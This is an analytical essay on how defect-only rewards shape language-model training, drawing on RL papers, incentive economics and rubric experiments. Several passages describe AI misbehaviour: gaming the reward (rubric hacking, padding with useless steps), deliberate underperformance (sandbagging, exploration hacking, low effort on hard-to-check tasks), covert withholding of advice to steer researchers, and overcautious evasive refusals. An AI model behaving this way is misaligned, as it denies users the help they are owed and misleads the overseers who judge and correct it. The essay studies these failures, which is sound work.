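Suppose the policy writes eight plans, and only one has a defect. With a penalty of 1, the defective plan's advantage is −2.65. Each of the other seven has an advantage of +0.38, whether it is worth 1 or 10, so the policy becomes more likely to write each of them.

If all eight plans are defect-free, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes no gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model), leaving only the KL penalty, if there is one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates, so training on these problems mainly held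 the model close to where it had started.

Like tied pairs, tied groups become more common as the policy improves. If each plan has a 60% chance of being defect-free, all eight are defect-free in under 2% of groups. This rises to 43% when the chance is 90%, and to 92% when it is 99%. Training on defects therefore slows down on tasks where the policy reliably avoids them, even if its shortfall on those tasks is large.

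*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several remedies for tied groups. DAPO replaces them with groups whose outputs differ in reward, and GRESO tries to predict which tasks will tie and skips them. Both save computation by moving training to tasks that still produce such differences. RL-ZVP builds a training signal from how uncertain the policy was about each piece of text, but that uncertainty doesn't measure how good a plan is. None of the three would teach the policy that one defect-free plan is better than another.

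### The case for penalties

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should rely more on penalties. Which of two answers is better depends on who is asking and why, and no finite set of comparisons can capture this. People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models trained on their preferences learn flattery. But errors are separate and checkable. "Paris is the capital of Germany" is false no matter who reads it. Each new prohibition removes some outputs without restoring any, so Cheng claims that with enough prohibitions, whatever remains is approximately acceptable.

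The worry about flattery is reasonable, and it fits the finding by Tripathi and colleagues that a more assertive tone can reverse a comparison. But the last step of the argument doesn't rule out a large shortfall. In the three-type example, the plans left by a perfect set of prohibitions may all be acceptable in the sense that nothing is wrong with them, but they are worth anything from 1 to 10, and 41% are worth 1. Cheng quotes a saying that the chess grandmaster usually wins by not losing, but the player who made a quiet move instead of winning the queen wasn't losing and still missed a much better move.

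Cheng partly concedes this. He accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to capture in negative rules, and would leave them to preference learning while using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. The disagreement is then mostly about how much of an output's value prohibitions can't describe. That may be very little for an answer to a factual question, but it is probably most of the value of a research plan.

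Some of Cheng's evidence comes from mathematics. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found that training only on penalties for wrong answers worked well. The task in that paper avoids two of the problems above, because an answer is either correct or not, so correct answers don't differ in value, and an empty answer counts as wrong.

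Their analysis of the gradient also shows where the probability goes. When the policy picks a wrong word, the update lowers that word's score and raises the score of every other word in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a policy is choosing how to begin a solution. It picks a wrong approach that has probability 0.5, while a common sound approach has probability 0.4 and a rare sound one has 0.1. The scores change in the ratio

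wrong −0.25, common +0.20, rare +0.05

The common approach gets four times the boost of the rare one, even if the rare one is far better. An update of exactly this size makes the common approach 4.65 times as likely as the rare one, up from 4 times. Under the formula for π*, defect-free outputs kept their old proportions, but these updates have no KL penalty, so common outputs can become even more likely relative to rare ones. Zhu and colleagues note that developers often use a very small KL penalty, or none, when training models to reason.

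Other work on rewards in general suggests the same. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a policy towards a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* adds that even the policy that best satisfies the training objective tends to concentrate its probability when regularisation is weak or rewards are equal. If the starting policy seldom proposes ambitious plans, a defect-only reward may therefore make them rarer, even when they have no defects.

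Zhu and colleagues consider it a benefit that updates stop once the model avoids mistakes, because this keeps the model from becoming overconfident in a few answers. This makes sense when every correct answer is equally good. For research plans, it means that learning stops once the plans have no defects, regardless of how valuable they are. Zhu and colleagues also switched off GRPO's subtraction of the average reward, which would have stopped learning even earlier. Every wrong answer in their setup scored −1, so subtracting the average would have left nothing to learn from.

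### What economists found about measured and unmeasured work

Economists found a similar problem with wages. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics replied that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, so a fixed salary would be better.

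Their model shows when the critics are right. Suppose a school can measure effort on basic skills but not effort on reasoning, and teachers put some effort into reasoning without being paid for it. Let B₁ and B₂ be the benefits of a little more effort on basic skills and on reasoning, and let s be the amount of reasoning effort that each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces. If the teacher doesn't mind financial risk, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

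B₁ − s × B₂

If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and s is 0.3, the bonus should be 0.4. If s is 0.5, the bonus should be zero, and above that the school should pay teachers less for higher scores. If the two kinds of effort support each other, s is negative and the bonus should be larger than B₁.

In another of their examples, a homeowner hires a builder. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and a job with none of these is worth nothing to her. The builder is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides them. If she pays him a fixed wage, he will divide them as she asks. If she adds any bonus for finishing on time, however small, he earns more by spending an hour on speed than on advice, so he stops giving advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best here, even if the builder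 doesn't mind risk.

Defects are like the finishing date, and the choice of a worthwhile plan is like the advice. A policy has no wages or working hours, but training without a reward would leave it at the starting policy, which is roughly equivalent to the fixed wage. In the three-type example, the developers would also have done better to stop there, because a policy that can only choose the type averages 3.29 with no further training and 0.98 after heavy training on defects.

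Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to someone else. For research plans, one model could choose the programme and another could correct the errors in the proposal. Penalties for defects would then train only the second model, which can't avoid the penalties by switching to a safer programme.

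Manso (2011) finds in *Motivating Innovation* that the best way to motivate a manager to innovate is to tolerate or even reward early failure and to reward success in the long run. For executives, this could mean stock options that they can't use for many years, together with generous payments if they lose their jobs.

A two-year example shows why early failure matters. A laboratory can use a familiar method worth 5 a year, or try a new one with a 30% chance of working. If the new method works, it is worth 12 in each year. If it fails, the laboratory gets nothing in the first year and returns to the familiar method in the second. The familiar method yields 10 over the two years. The new one yields

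0.3 × 24 + 0.7 × 5 = 10.7

So the laboratory should try the new method. But judged on the first year alone, the method is worth only 3.6 on average and fails 70% of the time. A reward that subtracts for failures and adds nothing for success would always favour the familiar method, whether it covered one year or two. Such a reward is stricter than one that penalises defects in the plan, because a sound plan can fail through bad luck. Developers who judge research agents by whether their experiments worked may unintentionally use this stricter reward.

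### Who chooses among equally rewarded outputs?

This section has so far assumed that the policy has no aims of its own. It would be more worrying if the policy had aims and pursued them by choosing between outputs that earn the same reward. *Unexploitable search*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, calls the choices that a reward leaves open *free parameters*. In its main example, researchers ask an AI system which experiments to run first. Each piece of advice is sound in what it covers and could pass a search for defects, but the system consistently leaves out things that the researchers have overlooked.

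In the three-type example, a policy that can recognise defects in its own plans and has no KL penalty could write any mixture of defect-free plans without losing reward. The plans' average value could be anywhere from 1 to 10, and the developers would see the same perfect score in every case.

The post proposes making such choices random through a game between two AI players. Bob secretly picks a test for some undesirable property, and then Alice writes an output. Bob wins if her output fails the test and he can write another with a similar reward that passes. Alice doesn't know the test, so she can't safely favour any one kind of output. If both players had unlimited computing power, she would choose evenly among all the high-reward outputs. The post also assumes that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar reward, and concludes that at least half of Alice's outputs would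 be good.

A commenter objected that half is a poor guarantee, and that the game could even push a well-behaved Alice towards bad outputs for the sake of variety. The post's defenders replied that bad outputs would be rarer among high-reward outputs than the post assumes. Even if they are right, randomness only stops the policy from systematically choosing the worst plans. The expected value of a random choice among defect-free plans is their average value, so most of the shortfall remains.

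In another reply in the comments, a commenter argues that evaluators comparing two answers would prefer the one that pointed out what the researchers had overlooked, provided that they could recognise the problem once someone mentioned it. Developers can build such comparisons into the reward. A policy that withheld the advice would then receive less reward, and the commenter would call withholding it *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability.

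The objection seems right for advice that evaluators can understand, as long as at least one candidate answer gives that advice. The commenter mentions one reason why none might, *exploration hacking*, in which a policy avoids producing the outputs that training would reinforce.

The reply to this comment names two cases in which comparison might still fail. In the first, a policy can easily find a harmful output, but nobody can find an argument that would explain the harm to a human. In the second, each step of a long project looks fine to evaluators who can't see how the steps fit together. The commenter disputed only that the example of withheld advice was such a case.

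Another suggestion in the comments was to penalise the policy for departing from how a capable human would continue the work. The human would then replace the starting policy in the formula for π*, so the choice among equally rewarded outputs would follow human habits. The reply was that this needs a steady supply of human work and could limit the system to human ability. The policy would also inherit human shortfalls. For example, a reviewer who has never thought of Programme B won't make the policy more likely to propose it.

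### When a defect-only reward is the right one

On some tasks, nearly all that matters is avoiding defects. Let the value of an output again be V = U − D, where D is now the value lost to its defects and U is what it would be worth without them. Suppose U differs by at most δ among the available outputs. A policy that always chooses the output with the smallest D then has a shortfall of at most δ, since its choice is no worse than any other on defects and at most δ worse on everything else. For example, when converting a patient's prescription from one unit to another, all correct conversions are equally useful, so δ is close to zero.

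Very harmful errors can also justify the cautious choice when the policy can't predict them. Suppose a defective plan causes a loss of L instead of being worth half as much. The average values of the three types become

- ambitious: 3 − 0.7L
- routine: 2.8 − 0.3L
- hedged: 0.95 − 0.05L

Ambitious plans are best when L is below 0.5, and routine plans are best from 0.5 to 7.4. Above 7.4, the hedged plans that a defect-only reward favours are the best of the three, but above 19 having no plan is better than any of them.

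But if the policy can tell which plans are defective, it should write the defect-free ambitious ones however large L is. Catastrophic errors are a reason to penalise defects heavily, but developers can still reward value as well. Leaving value out makes more sense when they can't measure it reliably, because a policy rewarded for value might then accept a real danger for a benefit that only looks large. Developers also lose almost nothing by leaving value out when the alternatives differ little.

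Abstaining also has to be safe. A model that declines to convert a prescription delays a pharmacist by a few minutes, but for an autopilot in the middle of a landing, ceasing to give instructions is itself an error.

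## What has happened when such rewards were used in training?

Nobody appears to have trained a policy to write research plans using a reward that only penalizes defects, and then measured how good the plans were. But developers have used rewards that are partly defect-only, and others with the opposite imbalance. Both show what happens to the qualities a reward leaves out.

### Assistants that avoided the question

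The oldest example is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai, Jones and colleagues. In ordinary conversations, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies. In others, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which training then discouraged. The resulting assistants often gave evasive answers to sensitive questions. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), attributes this to crowdworkers' preference for evasive replies to harmful requests.

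The harmlessness half of this reward is close to a defect-only reward. A reply that declines to say anything contains no harm, so no other reply can beat it on harmlessness. Having crowdworkers compare replies in pairs didn't prevent this, because they were comparing only one kind of defect. The helpfulness half kept the assistants from refusing everything. The evasiveness therefore fits the prediction about empty answers, but because the reward was mixed, we can't tell how evasive a defect-only reward would have made the assistants.

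OpenAI later changed what its safety training scores. Earlier training taught a model to decide from the user's request whether to answer or refuse. The method in OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores the whole answer for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, each between 0 and 1, and multiplies the two:

reward = s × h

Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A flat refusal is safe but useless, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. A warning that names the products and explains what to do after breathing the fumes might score 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. Instructions for making as much gas as possible score 0, however helpful they are, because their safety score s is 0. A defect-only reward would give the refusal and the warning the same score.

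OpenAI reported that models trained this way were both safer and more helpful, particularly on requests that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose. These results come from the company's own tests, but they suggest that models can be safe without being as evasive as earlier ones were.

### Correct steps that add nothing

A *process reward model* scores each step of a policy's solution to a mathematics problem, whereas an *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues added step scores to the reward, and the policy learned to repeat steps that were correct but unnecessary. If each correct step earns 0.9 points, a 10-step solution earns 9 and a 100-step solution earns 90, even if the last 90 steps only restate the first 10.

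This reward adds points for correct steps, while a defect-only reward subtracts points for errors. Both check only whether a step contains an error, not whether it helps solve the problem. A useless but correct step therefore gains points under this reward and loses none under a defect-only one. The policy learns to write too much when correct steps earn points and too little when errors lose them.

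One of the corrections Gao and colleagues proposed subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero. Good steps earn nothing and poor ones lose points, so this part of the reward only penalizes defects. The policy still earns a separate reward for a correct final answer, so this doesn't encourage empty answers.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step should earn the change it makes to the chance of eventually reaching the right answer:

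progress = chance of success after the step − chance before it

Restating the question leaves the chance where it was and earns nothing. Padding can't raise the total either. If the chance starts at p₀ and the successive steps change it to p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the intermediate terms cancel:

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁) = pₙ − p₀

A solution that starts with a 40% chance of success can therefore receive at most 0.6 in reward for progress, however many steps it has. A step that contains a mistake can still receive some reward if it makes the right answer more likely, for example by introducing an approach that the policy then corrects.

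Measuring progress also compares a step with its alternatives. The chance of success before a step is an average over all the next steps the solver might take, so a step makes positive progress when it is better than the solver's average next step. Suppose the solver has four equally likely next steps, which would bring the chance of success to 20%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average is 50%, so the third step makes 10 points of progress, even though it is 30 points worse than the fourth.

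The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this model the *prover*. Using the policy itself as the prover adds nothing, because the training update is then the same as with the outcome reward alone. A very strong prover doesn't help much either, since it can recover from almost any step.

To see why, suppose the policy succeeds 20% of the time after a good step and 5% of the time after a poor one. Suppose also that the prover is the same policy with K attempts, and that it succeeds if any attempt is right. Its chance of success is then 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the policy's chance of success on one attempt.

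| Attempts by the prover | After the good step | After the poor step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 8 | 83% | 34% | 50 points |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.4% | 0.6 points |

The prover with eight attempts separates the two steps best. Setlur and colleagues also find that a prover can improve a policy stronger than itself.

When Google's Gemma 2 models were trained with a reward for progress added to the outcome reward, they reached an accuracy more than 6% higher than with the outcome reward alone and needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples. The progress reward goes far beyond penalizing defects, since it gives credit for getting closer to a goal. But the goal is still a right answer, so the reward can't distinguish between two correct solutions of different value. To use it for research plans, a developer would have to base it on the expected value of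 the result instead of the chance of being right, and expected value is much harder to estimate.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) extend the idea in *AgentPRM* to agents that shop online, navigate websites or play text games. They point out that these agents' actions often aren't clearly right or wrong. An agent that opens the wrong page can go back, and one that leaves a page to log in seems to move away from its goal of posting a comment, even though it can't post without logging in. A reviewer looking for defects could easily object to the login and miss a series of harmless clicks that makes no progress.

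Their reward model learns to predict both the chance of success after an action and how much the action changed that chance. They tested it by having an agent generate many possible actions at each step and continue only from those with the highest scores. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a small agent model, Qwen2.5-3B, succeeded on 76.0% of tasks in the widest search. It succeeded on 54.5% with a reward model trained only on the chance of success, and 57.0% with one trained to judge the outcome. On BabyAI, a simple game, the results with the first two reward models differed by less than a point. The agent was not trained during these searches, so the results show that the scores help to choose actions, but not what an agent would learn from being trained on them.

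### Penalising only what follows the first mistake

An ordinary outcome reward penalises every step of a failed solution, including the good ones. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 failed solutions and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the first error came about a third of the way through.

Their method gives a correct solution a reward of 1. In a failed solution, the part before the first error earns 0.5 and everything after it earns 0. Training then subtracts the group's average. Suppose a policy writes four solutions, of which one is correct and three go wrong after 40% of their length. The failed solutions average 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 each, so the group's average is (1 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 0.4, and the policy receives

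- +0.6 for the correct solution
- +0.1 for the parts before the errors
- −0.4 for the parts after them.

An ambitious approach that fails late keeps some credit for how it began, whereas a plain outcome reward would discourage all of it.

This also helps when every solution fails. If all four go wrong after 40% of their length, the group's average is 0.2, so the early parts receive +0.3 and the later parts −0.2. A plain outcome reward would give every solution the same score, leaving the model nothing to learn from. But if all four solutions are correct, each earns 1 and the group is tied as before. The method creates differences in reward among failures but not among successes, so it doesn't penalize a defect-free output for being worse than another.

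Across eight sets of mathematics problems, the method raised average accuracy modestly, from 33.7% to 35.4% for one model, from 36.6% to 38.0% for a second and from 42.9% to 44.8% for a third. The models could also solve a wider range of problems. On competition problems from AIME, the share that the second model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 53.3% to 59.9%.

Another of their results is weaker than it looks. For 8 of 30 difficult questions, the model failed in all of its first 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the good beginnings. But the model continued each of the 32 beginnings 32 times, which gave it up to 1,024 more tries at each question. Some of those successes might have come from the extra attempts alone.

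Liu and colleagues at first rewarded the whole correct beginning, and the policy responded by splitting its reasoning into many more steps. This moved material out of the faulty step into small correct ones, so more of the text earned a reward. They fixed most of this by withholding the reward from the last stretch before the error. As with the needless steps that Gao and colleagues found, the problem arose because the reward depended on whether steps were correct, regardless of whether they were useful.

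### Rubrics that reward inclusion

For questions without a single right answer, many developers now use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a judge model checks one by one. A rubric can include penalties for defects, but most of its criteria are usually things the answer should contain.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 criteria from rubrics for 500 questions. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about what to avoid, a group that also includes checks on whether a statement is true, carried only 8.6%. The researchers suggest this is because someone can list what a good answer should mention, but not all the ways an answer could mislead or ramble.

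Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With weights of 0.902 for inclusion and 0.086 for avoidance, the first change added about 13.4 points to the reward, nearly 80 times the 0.17 points that the second subtracted.

A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the results. In the medical experiment with the more accurate of two training judges, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% when it did not. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

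With a weaker judge in training, the policy also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the medical experiment, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21% and overall quality fell less than half as much, but the policy still got worse at things the rubric barely measured.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger reversal. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. They scored its answers in two ways on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. *Coverage* uses detailed criteria written for each question, much like those in training. *Appropriateness* uses criteria written by practising physicians and not used in training, such as whether the answer states clearly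 that the patient needs emergency care.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

An experiment on the untrained model shows why this behaviour earns a higher reward. The researchers edited the model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming another medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. An answer with both changes would score about 6 points higher. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion penalised it.

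### Are the criteria or the sum to blame?

Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave out important ways to fail. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on adding up the scores for each criterion, which lets a policy make up for missing one essential criterion by meeting several easy extra ones. Its alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

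Suppose a group has three criteria of weight 1: the right decision about urgency, which the policy gets right 20% of the time, and two reminders, which it includes 50% and 90% of the time. Under a sum, raising any of these probabilities by 40 points is worth 0.4. If all three must hold, and each is met independently, the group's expected reward is

3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27

Raising the first reminder from 50% to 90% now adds only 0.216, while raising the decision from 20% to 60% adds 0.54, so the policy gains most by improving its weakest essential criterion.

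Grouping the original criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the drop during training. ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, which specifies a defect that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. With ProRubric, appropriateness reached 36.8 and coverage was 35.0. Without the failure clauses, appropriateness reached 34.5, so penalising defects probably helps a little when the rest of the reward is for including content.

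Other remedies helped much less. Answers that were 42% shorter still scored only 27.1 for appropriateness. A stronger KL penalty restored the score, but only by keeping the policy close to the starting model. Fine-tuning a model on sample answers released with the same rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the data alone did not cause the low scores.

These results support the case against summing criteria, but even ProRubric stayed 17 points below the untrained model. Group scores are still added together, so a policy can keep earning credit from easy groups. In science, where criteria require things like a derivation and naming a term isn't enough, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points. How criteria are combined therefore explains part of the loss, and missing criteria may well explain much of the rest.

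The size of the loss is also uncertain because a model, not the physicians, applied the physicians' criteria. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained medical model in about two thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. In writing, both overwhelmingly preferred the trained model. The same kind of reward can evidently help when adding material improves an answer.

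Both studies support the general claim that optimisation can damage qualities the reward gives little or no weight, but neither tests a reward that only penalises defects. Their rewards make answers longer, whereas a penalty for defects would tend to make them shorter and vaguer.

### Why the best outputs matter most

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask which mistakes in a reward do the most harm. They start from the earlier formula for the best policy, in which the reward appears in an exponent. The starting policy's outputs have true ranks from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the reward is a ranking of the same outputs that may contain mistakes. After training, an output that the reward places at u has a weight proportional to e^(u/β), where a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

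At β = 1, the top 10% of outputs by reward receive about 15% of the probability. At β = 0.1, they receive 63%, and the bottom 10% receive less than 0.01%. The policy then almost never produces poor outputs, so errors in ranking them hardly matter.

If a reward ranks the top half of the outputs correctly and the bottom half in reverse, the policy still converges on the best output as optimisation gets stronger. If the top half is in reverse instead, the output with the highest reward is only of median quality, so the policy ends up no better than a typical output from before training. Zhang and colleagues find that ranking only the top 10% correctly brings the policy close to the best possible result under moderate optimisation.

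Their theorem covers wrong rankings, while a defect-only reward creates ties, but the same formula can be used to calculate how much those ties limit improvement. Suppose the defective outputs are the worst ones. If half of the outputs are defective, removing them raises the average rank from 0.5 to 0.75. If the starting policy is better and only a tenth are defective, removing them raises it only to 0.55.

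To get rewards that separate the best outputs, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the current rubric and two answers, and asked it to turn the differences between the answers into new criteria. Over several rounds, they scored a pool of answers with the rubric and used the top two for the next comparison. "Great" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and "good" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model. The most diverse pools drew on several strong models.

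They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each rubric and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. They also tested how often each rubric picked the better of two answers, counting ties as wrong.

| Source of the rubric | Win rate on health questions | Accuracy on two strong answers | Accuracy on two weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
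| One good pair | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Adding criteria based on a comparison of one pair of great answers helped with judging strong answers but made little difference with weak ones. In one medical example, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 compared them and added a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them recommended.

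Good pairs also led more often to corrections of errors and new penalties, while great pairs led more often to finer distinctions, such as splitting a complex criterion into parts or asking for better evidence. Most of these differences were small. For example, 56.5% of the criteria that introduced penalties came from good pairs and 43.5% from great ones. Still, the pattern fits the idea that defects mainly separate poor answers from decent ones.

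GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the final answers. This was a deliberate choice to remove disagreements between writer and judge, but it probably makes the method look better than it is. HealthBench scores, a more independent check, rose from 0.300 with the first rubric to 0.351 with the last. The diverse pairs gave the highest win rate but not the highest accuracy on strong answers, so that accuracy doesn't fully explain the win rates. Even the best rubric failed to pick the better of two strong answers about half the time.

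A poor reward can also do more damage when selection is stronger. In the WebShop experiments by Xi and colleagues, the smallest model succeeded on 19.5% of tasks when it used an outcome reward model to search among a few actions, but on only 8.0% in the widest search. With their own reward model, widening the search raised its success rate from 30.5% to 62.5%.

### A penalty that grows until the agent does nothing new

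In the three-type example, a heavy enough penalty would leave only hedged plans. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove something similar for a method that chooses among an AI agent's proposed actions without training the agent. One of those actions is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person.

Several overseers, which can be small models or simple rules, give each action a score qᵢ. The penalty Δ for an action a is the total difference between its scores and those of the default a₀:

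Δ(a) = sum over the overseers of |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The method then picks the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), where U is the agent's own estimate of the action's value and λ is the level of caution. Suppose funding nothing is the default and has a value of 0, Programme A has a value of 3 and a penalty of 1, and Programme B has a value of 12 and a penalty of 6. The method chooses B when λ is below 1.8, A when λ is between 1.8 and 3, and funding nothing when λ is above 3.

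The vertical bars mean that any difference counts, including a favourable one. If the overseers score B far above the default, its penalty is as large as if they had scored it equally far below. The method can therefore drop an unusually good plan before any other.

After each action, the level of caution, λ, changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ measures the harm on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the acceptable average harm and η sets how fast λ changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation with ℓ = 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a safe action (ℓ = 0) lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 safe actions to undo one violation.

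Overman and Bayati prove that this keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below the target, whatever situations the agent meets, as long as the default is safe. They report that the actual rates closely matched the targets on a modified set of software problems and in text games that test ethical behaviour. In the games, the agent kept most of its reward.

The feedback that adjusts λ measures only defects, because a missed opportunity never counts as harm. But the choice of action still depends on U, and λ falls again while nothing goes wrong, so the agent doesn't keep choosing the default forever. The guarantee covers only harm, so an agent that always did nothing would satisfy it.

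### Little effort where checking is hard

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have observed that models make little effort on tasks whose results are hard to check. One would expect this from models trained with evaluators that could see mistakes but not missed opportunities. Such a model would work hard where effort changes its score, such as on passing a test, and do the minimum elsewhere.

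This observation doesn't come from comparing models trained on different rewards, however, so other explanations are possible. Models may be worse at such tasks or have had less training on them. Their developers may also have rewarded short answers to save money. Because the results are hard to check, an observer could also mistake a failed attempt for a lack of effort.

### Which predictions have held up?

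The best-supported prediction is that training neglects, and can damage, qualities that the reward measures poorly. Rubric experiments by two research teams confirm this in medicine, with both a weak judge and a more accurate one, though the results for writing show that damage is not inevitable. The evasive assistants support the narrower prediction that a policy will decline to answer when the reward penalizes only harm, at least on requests where the harm part of the reward dominates.

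The claim that learning stops when outputs tie also has good support from mathematics. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that finer rewards can restart learning when every attempt has failed. None of these experiments tried finer rewards on a group of defect-free plans that differ in value.

Two predictions remain untested. The first is that training leaves the relative frequencies of defect-free outputs unchanged. The second is that a policy that can't detect defects in its own outputs replaces ambitious plans with hedged ones. None of the experiments measured either effect, because none combined a defect-only reward with a separate measure of how good the defect-free outputs were.

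## Can evaluators rank research programmes before they are carried out?

The charity's reviewer can't measure two research programmes against each other in the way that anyone can time two computer programs or an engine can rate two chess moves. Often nobody has written the second proposal. Even when both proposals exist, nobody knows yet what either programme will produce. Once the charity has funded one, it seldom tries the other, so it rarely learns whether it chose well.

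Trying each programme once could mislead the charity, because Programme B may usually fail and still be worth more on average. The charity would need results from many similar programmes to see which kind to prefer.

AI research comes closest to having such records, because researchers test many methods on the same benchmarks and publish the scores.

### Predicting which of two methods will win

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used these scores in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* to test whether people or models can pick the better of two methods from descriptions alone. For example, they might have to predict which of two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules works more often. Both methods come from the same paper, since different papers often use different settings. The winner is the method that does better on most of the paper's benchmarks.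 The researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

The dataset has 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers. Each test pair includes at least one method published after June 2024, the main model's knowledge cutoff, so the model couldn't have learned the result in training.

The system combines GPT-4.1, which the researchers trained further on the 6,000 older pairs, with a search tool that finds and summarises earlier papers. It picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 with the same search tool was right in 51.9%, and other leading models of the time did about as well. Wen and colleagues describe these results as no better than guessing.

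For comparison, 25 researchers in language processing judged 45 pairs from their own specialities. Five people judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right for 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy on this kind of question could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. Counting only the best expert on each topic raised the human figure to 60%, but those experts were chosen based on their answers to the same pairs, which inflates the figure.

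An individual expert's answer matched the group's majority 75.1% of the time, but this figure overstates how much the experts agreed, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. If five people answered by tossing coins, each would match the majority 69% of the time.

A paper's own method usually beats the older ones it is compared with, so a model could score well by always picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues removed dates from the descriptions and found that the system did about equally well whether the newer or the older method had won. They also tested 289 other shortcuts suggested by a language model, such as preferring the more specialised method. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% on the rest. The system may therefore use such features a little, but it doesn't depend on them.

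The most accurate version picks a winner without giving reasons. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first, accuracy was only about 48%. This resembles the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between telling two summaries apart and explaining the difference. The charity could use a predictor of this kind to choose between two proposals even if no critic could say what was wrong with the rejected one.

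The hardest test used unpublished ideas that other researchers had carried out. The system had to predict whether each new idea would beat an existing method, and it was right for 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Coin tosses would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak. It also doesn't show that the system can choose between two new ideas, as a funder must.

### Can a small model learn this?

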